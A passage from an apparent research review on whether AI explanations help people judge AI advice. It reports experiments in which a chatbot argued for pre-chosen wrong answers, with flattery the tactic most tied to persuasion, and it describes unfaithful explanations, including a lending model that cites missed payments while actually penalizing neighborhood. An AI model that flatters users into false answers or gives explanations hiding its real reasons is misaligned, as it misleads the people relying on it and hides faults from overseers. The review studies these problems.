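Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested advice in general, not explanations of how an AI reached its advice. Undergraduates answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for answers the researchers had chosen in advance. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants, always wrong for others and, in some experiments, right half the time for a third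 group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's answer.

When participants received no feedback on their answers, the chatbot's record made no difference. In the fifth conversation, on questions where people had little confidence in their own answers, it persuaded 90% of those for whom it had always been right and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

A later experiment with 420 people used a harder test, in which the fifth question was one the participant had already answered correctly with great confidence. Everyone who switched answers was therefore following wrong advice. Some participants saw only a hint stating the supposed answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

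| Condition | Switched after four right answers from the AI | Switched after four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. With feedback, people learned to doubt the adviser that had been wrong, but they also became more willing to accept a false answer from the one that had been right.

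Overall, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after hints, so arguments and discussion more than doubled over-reliance. The reasons themselves may account for only part of this increase, since a conversation also allows other tactics, and flattery was the one most closely associated with success.

People had some ability to recognize a bad argument. On questions where participants felt confident, the chatbot persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. These figures come from the first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record. The difference disappeared on questions where participants were unsure, probably because they knew too little to notice what was wrong.

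### The average effect on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies in which people chose between options such as yes and no. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person given explanations would do better than about 54% of people given advice alone.

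Even this small benefit may be overstated. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples. The analysis measures accuracy, so an average near zero could result from a fall in under-reliance offset by a rise in over-reliance.

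*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates automatically, is more favorable to explanations. It found that the benefit of using AI over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. However, those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, whereas Haag's second comparison is between people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received it without them.

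*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical research, reports that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it. But in one of its main examples, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with both AI advice and heat maps, so the advice alone could account for the whole improvement.

### Making wrong advice easier to spot

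Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make advice easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with mazes, where an explanation could make checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. In lending, a loan officer can easily check "refused because of three missed payments" if the payment record is on the same screen, but can't tell from an application whether a list of 20 SHAP values is right.

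Another approach is to give people reasons against the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems, learning the right answer after each and rating their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

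The researchers then had the AI adjust its explanations to these ratings. If a person's trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. If trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Both kinds of explanation generally helped less when the AI showed them every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

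A forced 10-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so reasons against the advice may work partly by making people stop and think, whatever the reasons are. A message that the AI was "thinking", which contained no information about the problem, did not help people whose trust was low. The main practical difficulty is that these methods depend on measuring how much a person trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and the team could not estimate it accurately from their behavior alone.

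Feedback also seems to make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments to see when people and AI together did better than either alone. When the AI gave explanations, feedback showing the right answers was associated with better joint results, although the range of likely effects extended down to zero. Without explanations, feedback had no clear benefit. The paper cites a survey in which only six of 124 studies gave people such feedback.

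In many jobs, feedback arrives late or not at all. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. If she follows the model's advice to refuse someone, she never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so she can't learn from wrong refusals.

### Signs of competence or something to check

People who treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent will probably follow both right and wrong advice more often. If they instead use the explanation to check the advice, they will probably follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

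The results for text explanations, people without AI experience and explanations with no content fit the first pattern. The results for mazes and for reasons against the advice fit the second better. People seem able to use explanations to check the advice when they know enough about the subject and checking takes little effort. Otherwise, a longer or more fluent explanation may simply make the AI look more capable.

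Either way, people are judging the advice, not whether the explanation is faithful. Most studies of reliance do not measure faithfulness, and in several of these experiments the explanation could not have described how the AI reached its advice:

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues, highlighting | Chosen by the researchers | Calculated backwards from the advice |
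| Spillner and colleagues, text and bar charts | A simple trained model | SHAP values for that model |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, arguments | A reasoning model | A different language model |
| Warren and colleagues | A language model | The same model, with edits by the researchers |
| Jones and colleagues | Chosen by the researchers | A chatbot arguing for the chosen answer |
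| Srinivasan and Thomason, main experiments | A simulated AI with a set accuracy | A language model |

People do not seem to notice when an explanation fails to reflect how the AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them. They rated only 56.5% of the answering model's own reasoning traces as helpful. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

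An unfaithful explanation can still help someone make the right decision, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of heat maps that highlight random words. If a doctor is given a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of bronchitis, she can check that reason against the patient's symptoms, no matter who or what produced the explanation.

But this kind of checking can miss a fault in the model, just as passengers would accept "pedestrian ahead" from a car that brakes for painted stripes. Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant because of her neighborhood, but the explanation cites her three missed payments. The loan officer confirms that she missed them, which is a good reason to refuse her, and follows the advice. Researchers running an experiment would count this as appropriate reliance, even though the officer still wouldn't know that the model penalizes people for where they live. Researchers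 could test whether faithful explanations help people notice such faults by adapting the test proposed for that car, using applications for which the model's real reason leads to a wrong decision.
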